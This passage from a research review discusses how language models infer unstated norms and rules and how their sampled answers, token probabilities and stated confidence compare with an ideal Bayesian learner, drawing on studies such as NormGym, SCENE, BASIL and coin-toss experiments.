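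In *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) built pairs of histories on this principle. Their task has 16 positions in a row, each with one of two labels, and 8% of the labels are flipped at random. A simple rule gives the label "1" to every position from some threshold upward, while a richer rule gives it only to the positions in an interval. Suppose most of the evidence suggests a threshold at position 4. In one history, three exceptions fall above position 10, so the interval from 4 to 10 would explain them, while in the matching history the exceptions fall where no interval can explain them.

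The two histories in each pair are equally probable under the simple rules. Li and colleagues kept only pairs for which a learner limited to simple rules would make nearly the same prediction at an unseen position after either history. A learner that considers intervals should predict a different label there after each one. They divided the difference between the model's log-odds after the two histories by the same difference for an exact Bayesian. Like the slope, this ratio is 1 for a Bayesian and lower for a model that responds too little.

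They tested 14 checkpoints (saved training stages) of open models with seven or eight billion parameters. All but three made between 0.09 and 0.43 of the Bayesian shift. If the evidence should multiply the odds by 19, a model at the bottom of that range would multiply them by 1.3, and one at the top by 3.5. A low prior for intervals cannot explain such small shifts, because a Bayesian learner that gave the richer rules a prior of only 0.005 would still make more than 0.80 of the shift.

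The pattern of the models' predictions was also wrong. An interval from 4 to 10 should change predictions above position 10 but not those well below it. The models' predictions changed on both sides of position 10, with no jump there. A learner that knows only simple rules would behave roughly this way if it concluded that the threshold had moved. In the house example, this would be like seeing the spoiled food and becoming less sure that labels protect anything.

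Li and colleagues also asked 13 of the checkpoints to choose between keeping their simple rules, recording an exception, waiting for another observation, and paying a stated price to start using the richer rules. Refusing to pay can be the right choice. In one example, the interval explanation has a probability of 0.71, but the best choice still depends on the price, the number of rounds left and which position comes next. They therefore compared the models with a reference that calculates the value of each choice.

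At the points where this reference would pay, the models' label predictions had moved toward the interval rule 53% to 65% of the time. Ten of the 13 models never chose to pay there, and in the other three, their choices did not follow their predictions. Listing the failures in the prompt did not help. When the prompt stated how much the richer rules would gain per round, the models became more likely to pay, but the choices of 11 of the 13 did not depend on the price or the number of rounds left.

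Reasoning solved part of the problem. All three models that the researchers allowed to reason weighed a stated gain against the price and the remaining rounds in about the right proportions. But when the models had to work out the gain from the history, only Qwen 3 8B finished reasoning within the limit, and it failed to work out the gain. These are small models, and the best current ones may do much better. Still, the gap between their predictions and their decisions is another reason to measure norms and verdicts separately.

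### Right verdicts, wrong rule

In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) compared the rules a language model states with the labels it gives. They adapted an experiment in which people learn what an invented word such as "wudsy" means from labeled objects that differ in size, color and shape. After each set of objects, GPT-4 stated the rule it had inferred and labeled the next set. The study's Bayesian model built its rules from a supplied list of logical operations, with settings fitted to human answers.

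For the 34 rules that depend only on an object's own features, GPT-4 labeled 93.4% of the objects correctly in the last quarter of the task, about as many as people did. But by the end it had stated an equivalent of the true rule, meaning one that gave the right label to every object seen so far, for only 44.1% of the rules. The Bayesian model's most probable rule was equivalent for 82.4%. For one rule that picked out blue circles, GPT-4 answered "large and blue", which fitted 85% of the labels. On harder rules, which compare an object with others in its set, GPT-4 never stated an equivalent, while the Bayesian model did for 22.7%.

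GPT-4's labels agreed with the rule it had stated 96.3% of the time, so it was at least not inventing rules afterward that contradicted its labels. It seems to have found approximate rules that worked for most objects. This is a serious problem for judging norm learning by verdicts alone. A newcomer who thinks the house protects "everything in the fridge with a name on it" will be right about almost every yogurt but wrong about labeled bread in the cupboard. The test acts must therefore include diagnostic cases for likely approximations as well as for the listed norms.

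The comparison favors the Bayesian model, which started with operations suited to expressing these rules. Loo and colleagues also had no data on how often people could state the rules correctly, so 44.1% may not be poor by human standards. GPT-4 is also several generations old. The gap between GPT-4's labels and its stated rules is more informative than the exact score, because the same model produced both.

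How a model uses evidence depends partly on whether it considers the right candidates at all. *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, for the size principle, which moves the reference learner toward N1. It used the number game and a version with cities. In the cities version, a program that has produced Austin, Dallas and Houston is probably listing cities in Texas, although all three are also in the United States.

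The researchers compared each model's yes-or-no answers about new items with every rule on their list that fitted the examples. If a model follows the size principle, its answers should match the narrowest rule more closely as the number of examples grows from one to four. With an ordinary prompt, this mostly did not happen. Only GPT-4o improved, and only slightly, with three or four examples. The models said yes far too often; in the number game, Llama 3 8B accepted 85% of the numbers, while people accepted 24%.

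GPT-4o knew the relevant facts, since it was almost perfect when asked directly whether numbers were even, prime and so on. When the prompt listed these properties for the examples and the new number, its answers narrowed with more examples much as people's did. The weaker models improved less consistently. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that models need access to the candidate rules to show this narrowing. That is plausible, but listing the new number's properties also spared the models some of the work of checking whether the number fitted each rule.

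Their result contrasts with Bazigaran and Sohn's finding that o1-mini, after seeing one number, accepted almost nothing except that number. The two studies used much the same game but different models and prompts, and the models erred in opposite directions. In the house, the experimenter should therefore test the model both with and without the list of norms. If it moves toward N1 only when it has the list, it may have trouble coming up with N1 rather than weighing the complaints.

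### Training on a Bayesian's choices

Training can bring a model's choices closer to those the evidence supports. Tsvilodub and colleagues compared two versions of Gemma 2 9B on the flight task, one trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian and the other on the flights users actually chose. In each of the task's five rounds, the model has to predict which of three flights a user will choose. The user chooses according to hidden preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time.

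On new users, the version trained on the Bayesian's recommendations agreed with the Bayesian 84% of the time, and the version trained on true answers 69%. This comparison favors the first version, which was trained to agree, and doesn't measure how often either version predicted the user's choice. The first version's uncertainty was also closer to the Bayesian's: the entropy of its choice probabilities had a correlation of 0.61 with the entropy of the Bayesian's, compared with 0.30 for the second version. When the first version disagreed with the Bayesian, it also gave more probability to the Bayesian's second choice, and less to the third, than the second version did.

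A likely reason is that true answers are a noisy guide to what the evidence supports. Suppose many houses were simulated from the reference learner's prior. Among those with one complaint about labeled food, the true verdict on Ana's unlabeled milk would be "forbidden" in 44% and "allowed" in the rest. A model trained on true verdicts would be given contradictory answers to identical prompts and could learn the 44% only by averaging over many of them. Training on the Bayesian's probability would provide that figure directly. The flight study used only the Bayesian's best recommendation, which is less informative than a probability but doesn't vary when the evidence is the same.

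Tsvilodub and colleagues then tested whether the versions differed in their beliefs or in how they used them. They estimated each version's beliefs about the user from its internal activity and put these estimates into the Bayesian's formula for choosing a flight. Agreement with the Bayesian rose by only 2 percentage points for the version trained on the Bayesian's recommendations. It rose by 9 points, to 78%, for the version trained on true answers, so that version had encoded more about the user than its choices reflected.

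The researchers also altered the internal activity to insert a different belief. The version trained on the Bayesian's recommendations then made the choice the new belief implied 77% of the time, with equal weight given to cases where the choice should change and cases where it should stay the same. The other version did so 52% of the time, which is about chance. Inserting beliefs taken from the first version raised this to 61%, so better beliefs helped, but this version still used them poorly.

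## Experiments in which models infer an unstated norm

In most of the experiments so far, the hidden rule concerned coins, numbers or films. Three benchmarks from 2026 are closer to the shared house example. They put a model into a group with an unstated norm, which it can learn only from what the others do and how they react. All three mainly measure whether the model ends up behaving properly, so they reveal its uncertainty only indirectly.

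### A newcomer in a café

In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated café on a grid. The tested model controls a newcomer that must complete a task, such as ordering at the counter, and then leave. Programs control the other agents, and nearly all of these follow a hidden norm. If the newcomer breaks the norm, it loses 20 points, twice the reward for reaching a goal. A red cross marks any offender for one step, and every agent can see it. One agent's program always lacks the norm, so the newcomer can also learn from that agent's mistakes.

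The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary and fall into four families:

- 12 access norms restrict where agents may go (nobody may leave by the left door);
- 11 procedure norms restrict how or when they may move (only on even-numbered turns);
- 16 coordination norms fix the shape of a queue (a zigzag, for example);
- 11 allocation norms divide up doors, seats and space (each color group has its own door).

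The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm. At every step, the model chooses an action, writes its best guess of the norm and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. It then keeps its last guess through six test episodes, three in the café and three in another place, such as a bank. In each episode, the shortest route breaks the norm. Joint success means reaching both goals without ever breaking the norm.

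| Newcomer | Joint success in the café | Joint success elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best person on each of 25 norms | 88% | 88% |

Four small open models never scored above 4%. The human score uses the best performance on each norm, so a typical person would score lower.

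Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rate how well each of the 70,000 written guesses matched the true norm, on a scale from 1 to 7. Human raters agreed with about 70% of a sample of these scores, though they had already seen each score and the reasons for it. For the stronger models, scores rose quickly over the first 50 steps, then leveled off before the guesses fully matched the true norm, even though the newcomers kept breaking it and being penalized.

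The paper doesn't report whether the models were more confident when their guesses were correct. The models gave a confidence with each guess, so the researchers could still check whether the models became more confident after step 50 without becoming more accurate.

Guesses improved most after the model's own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after behavior that followed the norm. Li and colleagues conclude that models struggle to learn from others. Their setup may explain part of this difference. The model read about its own violations in a line of text, and its memory kept up to five older ones. Other agents' violations appeared only as crosses in the image, and the memory recorded where those agents had been but not whether they had received a cross. Even a perfect Bayesian with this memory would retain more from its own violations than from others', unless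 it included the others' violations in its written guess.

But the memory can't explain the paper's most striking example. For 56 steps, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within six squares of someone from another color group. Other agents made 173 such moves in that time, about three per step, and none received a cross. The model gave up the belief only after it was penalized itself.

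### What success hides

The 44% joint success rate depends on both inferring the norm and obeying it. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 90.7% of episodes when told the norm. If it could succeed only with the right norm, it would have inferred that norm in about 49% of episodes (0.440 divided by 0.907). This estimate may be too high, because a wrong norm can also lead to the right behavior.

In one example, the norm is that nobody may leave by the left door. Nine of the 50 norms concern doors. Three close one door to everyone, three make everyone use the same door, and three give the orange, green and blue groups a door each. A reference learner that considers only these nine and gives each a prior of 1/9 starts with an entropy of 3.17 bits. It is given the rule that every violation earns a cross, and it updates only on the crosses, not on which doors agents choose.

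| Event | Norms that still fit | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The orange newcomer leaves by the left door and gets a cross | 5 | 2.32 |
| A green agent leaves by the bottom door without a cross | 2 | 1.00 |
| A blue agent leaves by the right door without a cross | 1 | 0 |

After the second event, the norm could be either that nobody may use the left door or that everyone must use the bottom door. A model that gives each a probability of one half still has to write a single guess. One guess would earn the top score for correctness and the other a lower score, although the evidence supports both equally. In the test, a model that wrongly believes in the bottom-door norm would leave by the bottom door, break no norm and succeed. Leaving by the right door would distinguish the two norms, but the test doesn't require it.

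The rewards also make it hard to infer a model's probabilities from its behavior. The model loses 0.1 points per step, so it loses one point on a ten-step detour, and avoiding a route is worthwhile whenever the chance that it is forbidden exceeds 5%. A model that gives a prohibition a probability of 0.1 should therefore behave like one that gives it 0.9. This may help explain why Claude Opus 5 often ended with four or more rules in its written guess, of which 43% were neither part of the true norm nor implied by it. Some of these could be precautions rather than firm beliefs.

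The leveling off after step 50 has at least two possible explanations. The model may have become certain too early, or it may be ignoring evidence. Suppose only the two norms above remain, and the learner allows for overlooking one cross in 20. Each exit by the right door without a cross is then 20 times as probable under the left-door norm as under the bottom-door norm. The table gives the probability of the wrong norm, the bottom-door one.

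| Learner | Before | After one exit by the right door | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference learner | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Certain too early, but updates correctly | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Ignores other agents' exits | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

After one exit, both flawed learners could still write that everyone must use the bottom door. Only their probabilities tell them apart. To get these, an experimenter could save the model's context at step 50 and continue it in separate copies:

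1. In some copies, list the nine norms and measure the distribution over them with each available reading.
2. In others, ask whether leaving by each door is forbidden. This avoids showing the model the list, which could itself change its beliefs.
3. Add one or two exits by the right door and repeat both measurements.
4. Ask who left by which door and who received a cross. A model that can't answer has misread the image, so its error isn't one of updating.
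5. Tell the model the norm and see whether it obeys.

### Copying everything

In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), a small model, Gemma 3 4B, answers 50 difficult multiple-choice questions and can consult two other agents. The agents share their reasoning only if the model's message follows a hidden norm, such as including a check mark or starting with the invented word "gramblix". Otherwise they reply "No response." The researchers used 48 such norms.

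Newcomers that had only a memory of past discussions rarely followed the norm, even when a much stronger model took the role. Wynn and colleagues then added a component that edited the newcomer's messages to fit the norm. The most successful version made each message resemble the other agents' messages, without ever stating a rule, and followed the norm 61% of the time on average. Another version described the norm and then applied the description, and its average ranged from 6% to 63% depending on the model that ran it. A model can evidently follow a norm well without writing down any belief about it.

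The results also depended on how hard a norm was to carry out. Success averaged 61% for norms that required only inserting a symbol or fixed phrase, but 17% for norms that required using a word an exact number of times. The lower rate could mean that the model didn't infer the exact number or that it couldn't count its own words. Telling the model the norm, as in NormGym, would help separate these explanations.

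Some differences clearly don't come from the norms themselves. With Qwen3 8B as the editor, messages began with "gramblix" 62% of the time when the norm required it, but with "zorbax" only 1.6% of the time when an equivalent norm required that word. A reference learner would treat the two invented words alike.

The researchers then gave individual agents habits that nobody enforced. The better a model followed the norm, the more it also copied these habits. In one case, the norm was to include a lightning bolt, but the model described it as also requiring a star and the words "side" and "velmish".

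Copying everything can be sensible, since an extra star does almost no harm and missing the real norm ends the discussion. But it also stops the newcomer from learning the norm from its own messages. If "lightning bolt" and "lightning bolt and star" start out equally probable, they stay equally probable no matter how many messages with both symbols are accepted. The newcomer would have to learn from the other agents' messages to each other, since those agents don't all share the same habits.

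To make it harder for models to copy every habit just in case, Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and introduced habits such as opening with a sonnet. Both accuracy and norm-following fell steeply in nearly every setup, and Gemma 4 31B lost more than half of each. They conclude that the models imitate behavior without working out which parts the group enforces. I find this convincing about what the models did, but less convincing about what they believed, because the prompts mostly asked for one concrete instruction. That left no room for a model to say it was certain about the lightning bolt but unsure about the star.

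In one variant, the researchers did ask the model for confidence scores and passed them on to later steps. Norm-following on six norms rose from 20.0% to 20.9%, a negligible change given a standard error of about 15 points. The researchers don't report whether confidence was higher when the inferred norm was right.

Li and colleagues got a better result when they gave all the other agents in the café an irrelevant habit. GPT-5.6 Sol kept its perfect score on six of eight norms and never mistook the habit for the norm. However, this test was easier because they chose norms that the model had already mastered.

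### Disapproval in a group chat

*SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) places models in group chats set in situations that could occur among real people. In one, students discuss their exam results, and the norm is to answer bad news with a dark joke, not sympathy. A language model that knows the norm plays the other three or four members, who follow it and show disapproval when the tested model doesn't. The tested model can write a message, react to one or stay silent, and nobody tells it that there is a norm. Six models each took part in 1,000 chats of up to eight turns.

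The first measure is how often a model backed down within three turns of being sanctioned. Claude Opus 4.7 did so 84.3% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 79.7%, and four open models between 57.6% and 71.9%. Models backed down more often after direct criticism (80.4%) than after mocking imitation (61.4%). However, an apology counts as backing down, and a model can apologize in response to disapproval without having inferred which norm it broke.

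Jacniacki and Bilski also counted how often the others had demonstrated the norm before the model first broke it. More demonstrations went with a smaller share of later violations for Claude Opus 4.7 (a correlation of −0.33) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (−0.24), but the correlation was close to zero for the open models. The two leading models may have learned from the demonstrations. Easy norms could also produce this correlation, because a model would break them late, after many demonstrations, and seldom again. But the open models should then show the same effect, and they don't, so this is probably not the whole explanation. Comparing only chats with the same norm would settle whether the two leading models learned from the demonstrations.

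A set of opposing norms is the most useful part for studying uncertainty. Averaged over the models, compliance was 99.3% when the group expected informal address and 64.3% when it expected formal address. The gap could reflect a strong prior that chats are informal, or a writing habit that persists after the model has inferred the norm. To distinguish these, an experimenter could ask the model, in a separate copy of the chat, which form of address the group expects. If it answers "formal" but keeps writing informally, the prior doesn't explain the gap.

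### Invented and familiar norms

Invented norms prevent a model from succeeding by remembering a convention. They also resemble real norms, which are partly arbitrary. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, cite data from over 300 Indian villages on how landowners and laborers share a harvest. Almost everyone within a village used the same terms, but the terms differed even between villages with similar soil and rainfall. Knowing all about farming could help a newcomer narrow the options, but they would still have to learn the local terms.

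An invented norm doesn't guarantee a uniform prior. In one café test that included an irrelevant habit, the other agents paused after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol took the pauses as evidence of queueing and right of way, and missed the actual norm about a door. The experimenter should therefore measure the model's prior even when the norms are new to it.

That measurement matters more with familiar norms because the priors are likely to be stronger. The shared house could be tested in its familiar version and in an invented one, where meaningless symbols replace the 16 kinds of incident and everything else stays the same. Because the likelihoods are the same, each complaint should move the log-odds equally far in both versions, however strong the prior. If the log-odds move less in the familiar version, the model is weighing the evidence differently.

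*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) shows how to elicit probabilities for familiar moral questions before and after evidence. One of its three tasks uses Moral Stories, a dataset of short scenarios that each include a norm, an intention and an action. Suppose Anna skips a friend's wedding because it is too far away. The researchers ask the model for the probability that this is moral, which serves as the prior. They then add that Anna supports three children and can't take any more days off work, and ask again. In separate prompts, they ask how probable this evidence is if the action is moral and if it isn't. Much as Imran and colleagues did, they calculate the correct posterior from the model's own prior and likelihoods, then compare it with the posterior the model gave.

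The likelihood questions fit this case poorly because the morality of Anna's choice doesn't influence how many children she has. Suppose a model raises its probability that skipping the wedding is moral from 40% to 80%. This multiplies the odds by six, so the evidence should be six times as probable if skipping it is moral as if it isn't. But a model could easily give the evidence a probability of 10% in both cases. Bayes' rule would then leave the probability at 40%, and a sensible update would count as a large error. The house example avoids this problem because the norm does influence what people complain about.

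When models stated a probability directly, the root-mean-square gap between the stated and calculated posteriors ranged from 0.20 for GPT-4o mini to 0.45 for Mistral 7B. These figures combine moral scenarios, cultural acceptability and predictions about conversations, with no separate result for the moral scenarios. The calculated posterior was exactly 0 or 1 in about a sixth of cases across the experiments.

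Atwell and colleagues also had the user say "I believe" that the action was moral and give the same evidence as the reason. All six models moved toward the user's view, and by more than when the prompt attributed the opinion to a third person. Prompts about the house should therefore report complaints without stating what the user thinks the norm is.

Unlike the house example, the Moral Stories prompt states the norm, so the model is uncertain only about the verdict on an action. To measure uncertainty about norms, an experimenter would replace "the action is moral" with "the rule is N1" in every question, then do the same for N2 and N3.

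### No direct test yet

No published study appears to show a model a few labeled cases, give it a fixed list of norms and apply all three readings, so the evidence on this question is indirect. Atwell and colleagues compared several ways of getting probabilities, all of which relied on numbers the model wrote. The benchmarks with hidden norms contain the right kind of evidence but report no distribution over candidate norms.

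A training exercise in NormGym comes closest. Li and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, the history of an episode and a lettered list of norms, and rewarded it for choosing the right letter. Its accuracy on norms it hadn't trained on rose from 16.6% to 47.0%. In the full café test, where it had no list and also had to act, its joint success rate rose only from 0% to 3.9%.

The researchers scored only the chosen letter. Since the model's weights are public, an experimenter could apply all three readings to the same kind of prompt and compare the results with those of a reference learner. The exercise used histories of at least 50 steps, which usually provide enough evidence to identify the norm. A test of uncertainty would need shorter histories, in which several norms still fit the evidence.

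## Why the three readings disagree

Suppose a model has seen two complaints about labeled food. When an experimenter repeatedly asks which norm holds, the model answers N1 in 98 of 100 conversations. Its token probabilities give N1 0.60, and it states a confidence of 75%. The reference learner also gives N1 0.75, but that match could be a coincidence, and averaging the three numbers would only combine their errors. The experimenter can learn more by changing one part of the measurement at a time and checking which change brings the three numbers closer together.

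### Five causes and how to test for them

| Cause | Typical sign | Change that should remove the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| The readings answer different questions | Sampled answers are far more certain than stated confidence, or verdicts point to a different norm | Ask for decisions at several probability thresholds |
| Post-training has sharpened the outputs | Sampled answers and token probabilities are both too certain, by the same amount | Use the version of the model without post-training |
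| The model can't sample what it can state | Sampled answers are wrong even when the prompt gives the probabilities | Put a random number in the prompt |
| The surrounding text differs | Token probabilities change although the complaints stay the same | Take every reading from one identical prompt |
| The model reasons in one reading only | The gap is larger with reasoning than without it | Take every reading after the same reasoning text |

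Several causes can act at once, so a change that merely narrows the gap is still informative.

"Which norm holds?" gets a best guess, "Is the milk forbidden?" gets a verdict, and only stated confidence gives a probability. Correct answers to these questions can point to different norms. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.45 to N1, 0.30 to N2 and 0.25 to N3. Its best guess is N1. But the milk is forbidden with probability 0.55 and the shampoo with probability 0.25, so its best verdicts are "forbidden" for the milk and "allowed" for the shampoo, which match N2. Repeating the questions would make this contradiction look more solid, even though both answers follow from the same probabilities.

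Threshold questions recover a probability even from a model that always gives its best guess. The prompt tells the model to answer "forbidden" if the chance that the milk is forbidden exceeds, say, 20%. After two complaints, the reference learner puts that chance at 25%, so a model that matches it should answer "forbidden" at thresholds of 5%, 10% and 20% and "allowed" at 33%. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, used these four thresholds for other decisions and also worded each decision as a bet and as a pair of costs. For example, a bet that wins two points or loses one is worth taking when the chance of winning exceeds 33%. GPT-5.6 Terra switched answers close to the stated threshold in all three versions. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to switch when the decision was worded as a bet, so their threshold answers need checking against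 prompts that state the probability.

Sharpening affects both sampled answers and token probabilities, but may not affect stated confidence. Jang and colleagues, who found that post-training worsened sampling, also added different amounts of the weight changes from instruction training to the original model. With Qwen2.5, the average sampling error was 0.198 with none of the change, 0.459 with all of it and 0.519 with 125% of it. An experimenter with access to both sets of weights could do the same in the house. If sharpening causes the disagreement, the gap between token probabilities and stated confidence should grow steadily as more of the change is added. There may be a gap even with none of the change, because the original models also sampled poorly.

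A model that can't sample may also favor an answer for no good reason. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it picked 42 in 78% of calls, and when they ruled out 42, it picked 37 in 52%. Having the model work through a sampling algorithm hardly helped, because the model still had to supply the random number the algorithm needed. The experimenter's program can instead draw the number and include it in the prompt. The prompt then asks the model to divide the numbers from 1 to 100 among the norms according to their probabilities and name the norm whose range contains the drawn number. With the reference posterior, 1 to 75 would mean N1, 76 to 95 N2, and 96 to 100 N3. If sampling was the problem, the frequencies of the model's answers should now match its stated confidence.

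The problem also occurs with prompts that don't state the probabilities. Jang and colleagues also had GPT-4o answer opinion surveys in the role of various people. For 57% of person-question pairs, it gave the same answer all 50 times. Combining the answers of 100 simulated people gave an average distance of 0.46 from the real survey results, while asking the model once for the whole distribution gave 0.22. Some of the uniformity may be reasonable, since one person may well have one opinion, but combining role-played answers is a poor way to recover a population's spread of opinion.

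Differences in the surrounding text can raise or lower a reading. Kim and Kang's token scores for the same guesses rose nearly fivefold when the context changed, while the stated confidence stayed the same. To rule out this effect in the house example, the experimenter writes one prompt with the complaints, the three norms and the instructions for every kind of answer, and changes only the last line, where the model is asked for a letter or a distribution. Any remaining gap must come from that line or from how the model produces the answer.

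A letter and a confidence can disagree, even when both are accurate, if each was taken after a different piece of reasoning. Smolin and Wilder had models write five separate pieces of reasoning about a case, without asking for a number, and then asked for a probability several times after each piece. In Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, differences between the pieces accounted for about half the variation in the stated probabilities for a given case. The experimenter should therefore save each piece of reasoning up to the point where it names a norm, take all three readings from there, and only then average over many pieces.

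### How firmly a model holds an answer

Readings that agree now can differ after the next complaint arrives. Someone who has seen one head in two tosses of an unfamiliar coin expects heads half the time, and so does someone who has seen twenty heads in forty. One more head raises the first person's expectation to 60%, but the second person's to only 51%.

*Same Answer, Different Future* studies this difference in nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. The researchers gave the models a belief about a coin in several ways:

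- a record listed up to 64 tosses in order;
- a summary gave only the numbers of heads and tails;
- a source with a stated track record reported the chance of heads;
- an instruction told the model to assume a certain chance of heads;
- a change to the network's internal activity imitated the effect of a record, or copied part of a long record's activity into a short one.

They took two readings from each of the six models they ran themselves. The first, the continuation, is the probability that the next token in the sequence is heads. The second, the estimate, is the number of heads the model expects in the next 100 tosses, which they obtained from the token probabilities of the possible numbers. The estimate is close to a stated confidence. For the three largest models, they had only sampled estimates. A Bayesian would derive both readings from the same posterior and would treat a record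 and its summary as the same evidence.

In the three smallest models, with 8 to 12 billion parameters, the estimate followed statements much more than records. The difference was clearest in Llama 3.1 8B. In the table, 1 means a reading moves exactly as much as the share of heads in the prompt, and 0 means it doesn't move.

| Reading of Llama 3.1 8B | Record of 64 tosses | Stated rate |
|---|---|---|
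| Continuation (next token) | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Estimate | 0.02 | 0.99 |

An experimenter who used only records would conclude that this model's estimates ignore evidence, and one who used only stated rates would conclude the same about its token probabilities. The result for Qwen3 8B was less clear-cut, because its continuation followed the record at 0.45 and the stated rate at 0.38. Gemma 3 12B's continuation didn't follow the tosses in any usable way.

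A model has to condense a record of tosses before it can use it for an estimate, whereas a statement is already in the form an estimate needs. When Qwen3 8B wrote out a count of the heads first, its estimate followed a record of 64 tosses at 0.96, compared with 0.20 without the count. Larger models condensed records without writing anything. Qwen3.8-27B's estimate followed the record at 0.97, even though the model counted the heads correctly only 7% of the time.

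To measure how firmly a model holds a belief, the researchers appended new tosses and fitted a line to the reading:

reading afterwards = c + aπ + Sκ

Here π is the share of heads that the old evidence conveys and κ is the share among the new tosses. The slope a is how much of the old belief remains, S is how strongly the reading responds to the new tosses, and c is a constant. With m as the number of new tosses, the weight of the old belief is

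w = m × a / S

The weight w is the number of new tosses that the old belief is worth. A Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior, sees 64 tosses and then sees 16 more has a = 64/82 and S = 16/82, so w is 64. (The 82 includes two for the prior.) A model with a = 0.50 and S = 0.40 would have a weight of 20. Because w is a ratio, it stays the same if a reading halves every movement, so it is useful for comparing readings with different scales.

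Across the nine models, 64 tosses carried the weight of 20 to 53 tosses when presented as a record and 9 to 151 when presented as a summary. The models with hundreds of billions of parameters came no closer to 64 than those with eight billion. The result also depended on how the researchers asked for the estimate. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B for the expected number of heads in 100 tosses, no new evidence moved its estimate from a stated rate. When they asked for the probability that the next toss would be heads, the same stated rate carried the weight of 54 tosses.

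The researchers also made a simpler comparison without the formula. They paired records with summaries that had produced nearly the same estimate, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of the six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the record. In Qwen3.8-27B it moved 2.5 times as far after the record, and in Qwen3-32B it moved similarly after both. So no single correction for the difference between records and summaries works for all the models.

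Writing out the counts largely removed the difference in weight between the record and the summary. When three models wrote reasoning before answering, 64 tosses had a weight of 58 to 67 in either form. For Qwen3.8-27B, the record's weight rose from 28 to 63, while the summary's fell from 107 to 67. In nearly all their reasoning texts, the models added the old and new counts and calculated the answer from the total. They relied on these counts even when they had miscounted. In 183 cases, Qwen3.8-27B's written counts implied a different answer from the true counts, and in 179 of them it gave the answer that its own counts implied.

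The results for commercial models are better. Gemini 4 Argon, with reasoning switched off, gave both records and summaries a weight of 58 to 64. Claude Opus 5.5, whose reasoning can't be switched off, gave both 66. GPT-6 Sol without reasoning gave records 67 to 72 but summaries 39 to 49. The researchers could see only these models' replies, so they couldn't tell whether Gemini and Claude keep track of the evidence internally or work it out before answering.

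The researchers propose that models keep an answer without the evidence behind it, and recover the weight of that evidence by rereading the prompt each time. Their tests on internal activity mostly support this. In Llama 3.1 8B, changing the activity at the end of a record shifted the continuation about as much as a different record would have. After 16 new tosses, at most 12% of that shift remained, compared with 42% for a real record. Irrelevant text of the same length did not undo the shift. Qwen3 8B behaved similarly, but Qwen3.8-27B kept the inserted belief at least as well as one formed from a real record. Copying the activity at the end of a 64-toss record into a short record gave the short one no extra weight in either Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3.8-27B.

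Before running the models with 27 to 32 billion parameters, the researchers recorded seven predictions based on the smaller ones. The predictions that weight would depend on the question and on the form of the evidence held in five of six testable cases. The predictions about how it would depend on them held in only three of eight. The evidence that the effect exists is therefore much stronger than the evidence for its size or direction in any new model.

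### From tosses to complaints

If a language model learns about norms the way it learns about coins, listing five cases may give it a stronger or weaker belief than stating "four of five violations involved labeled food." This is an inference from the coin experiments, which did not test norms.

The two prompts have to contain the same evidence, but this pair doesn't. Under N1, only taking labeled food is a violation, so calling all five cases "violations" rules out N1 if one of them involved anything else. Replacing "violations" with "complaints" fixes that but doesn't specify what the fifth complaint was about. If it could have been about unlabeled food or shampoo, the reference learner gives N1 a probability of 0.65. If the list shows that it was about the unlabeled eggs, N1 gets 0.42 and N2 gets 0.56. A fair summary would read "four complaints were about labeled food and one was about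 unlabeled food that someone else had bought".

After a fair pair of prompts, the experimenter adds another complaint about unlabeled food to both. The reference learner's log-odds should then move by 4.25 toward N2, which brings N2 to 0.94. Because the house has three firm norms and a known noise probability, the posterior alone determines how the next complaint changes it. A coin can have any chance of heads, so the current prediction gives little information about how far the next toss should move it. If a model has the same posterior over the norms after the list and after the summary, but different posteriors after the added complaint, it isn't updating a single posterior over these norms by Bayes' rule.

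The experimenter can also ask the model to write a tally of complaints by type before each reading. If the list and the summary then lead to the same update, the model's trouble was with extracting the evidence from the prompt, not with using it.

### Beliefs decoded from the network

All three readings depend on what a model outputs, or could output. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked at the network's internal activity. They studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in three kinds of games in which players have to infer something hidden: a series of two-action games against an opponent with a fixed strategy, a form of poker, and The Chameleon, in which one player has to hide that they don't know a secret word.

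For most of the hidden facts, the researchers asked the model about the fact and also trained a decoder, a simple linear formula that predicts the fact from the model's internal activity just before it acts. The decoded beliefs were more accurate than the stated ones in four of five tasks: the opponent's strategy, the equilibrium of the game, an opponent's card and the identity of the player without the word. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers used a cruder method with no trained decoder.

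Decoded beliefs became less consistent with Bayes' rule over time. Sobotka and colleagues correlated changes in log-odds with the changes warranted by the opponents' actions, much as Imran and colleagues did. In the early rounds, decoded beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than stated ones. But by round 10 of the two-action games, the correlation for decoded beliefs had fallen below half its initial value. Llama 3.1 70B's updates were about the right size at first and too small later. Stated beliefs also became less consistent with Bayes' rule, though more slowly in two models that reasoned first, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

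One objection is that the decoder may estimate the opponent's strategy even if the model does not. The researchers train the decoder on the true answers, so if the model only stores the opponent's past actions, the decoder can learn to compute an accurate estimate from them.

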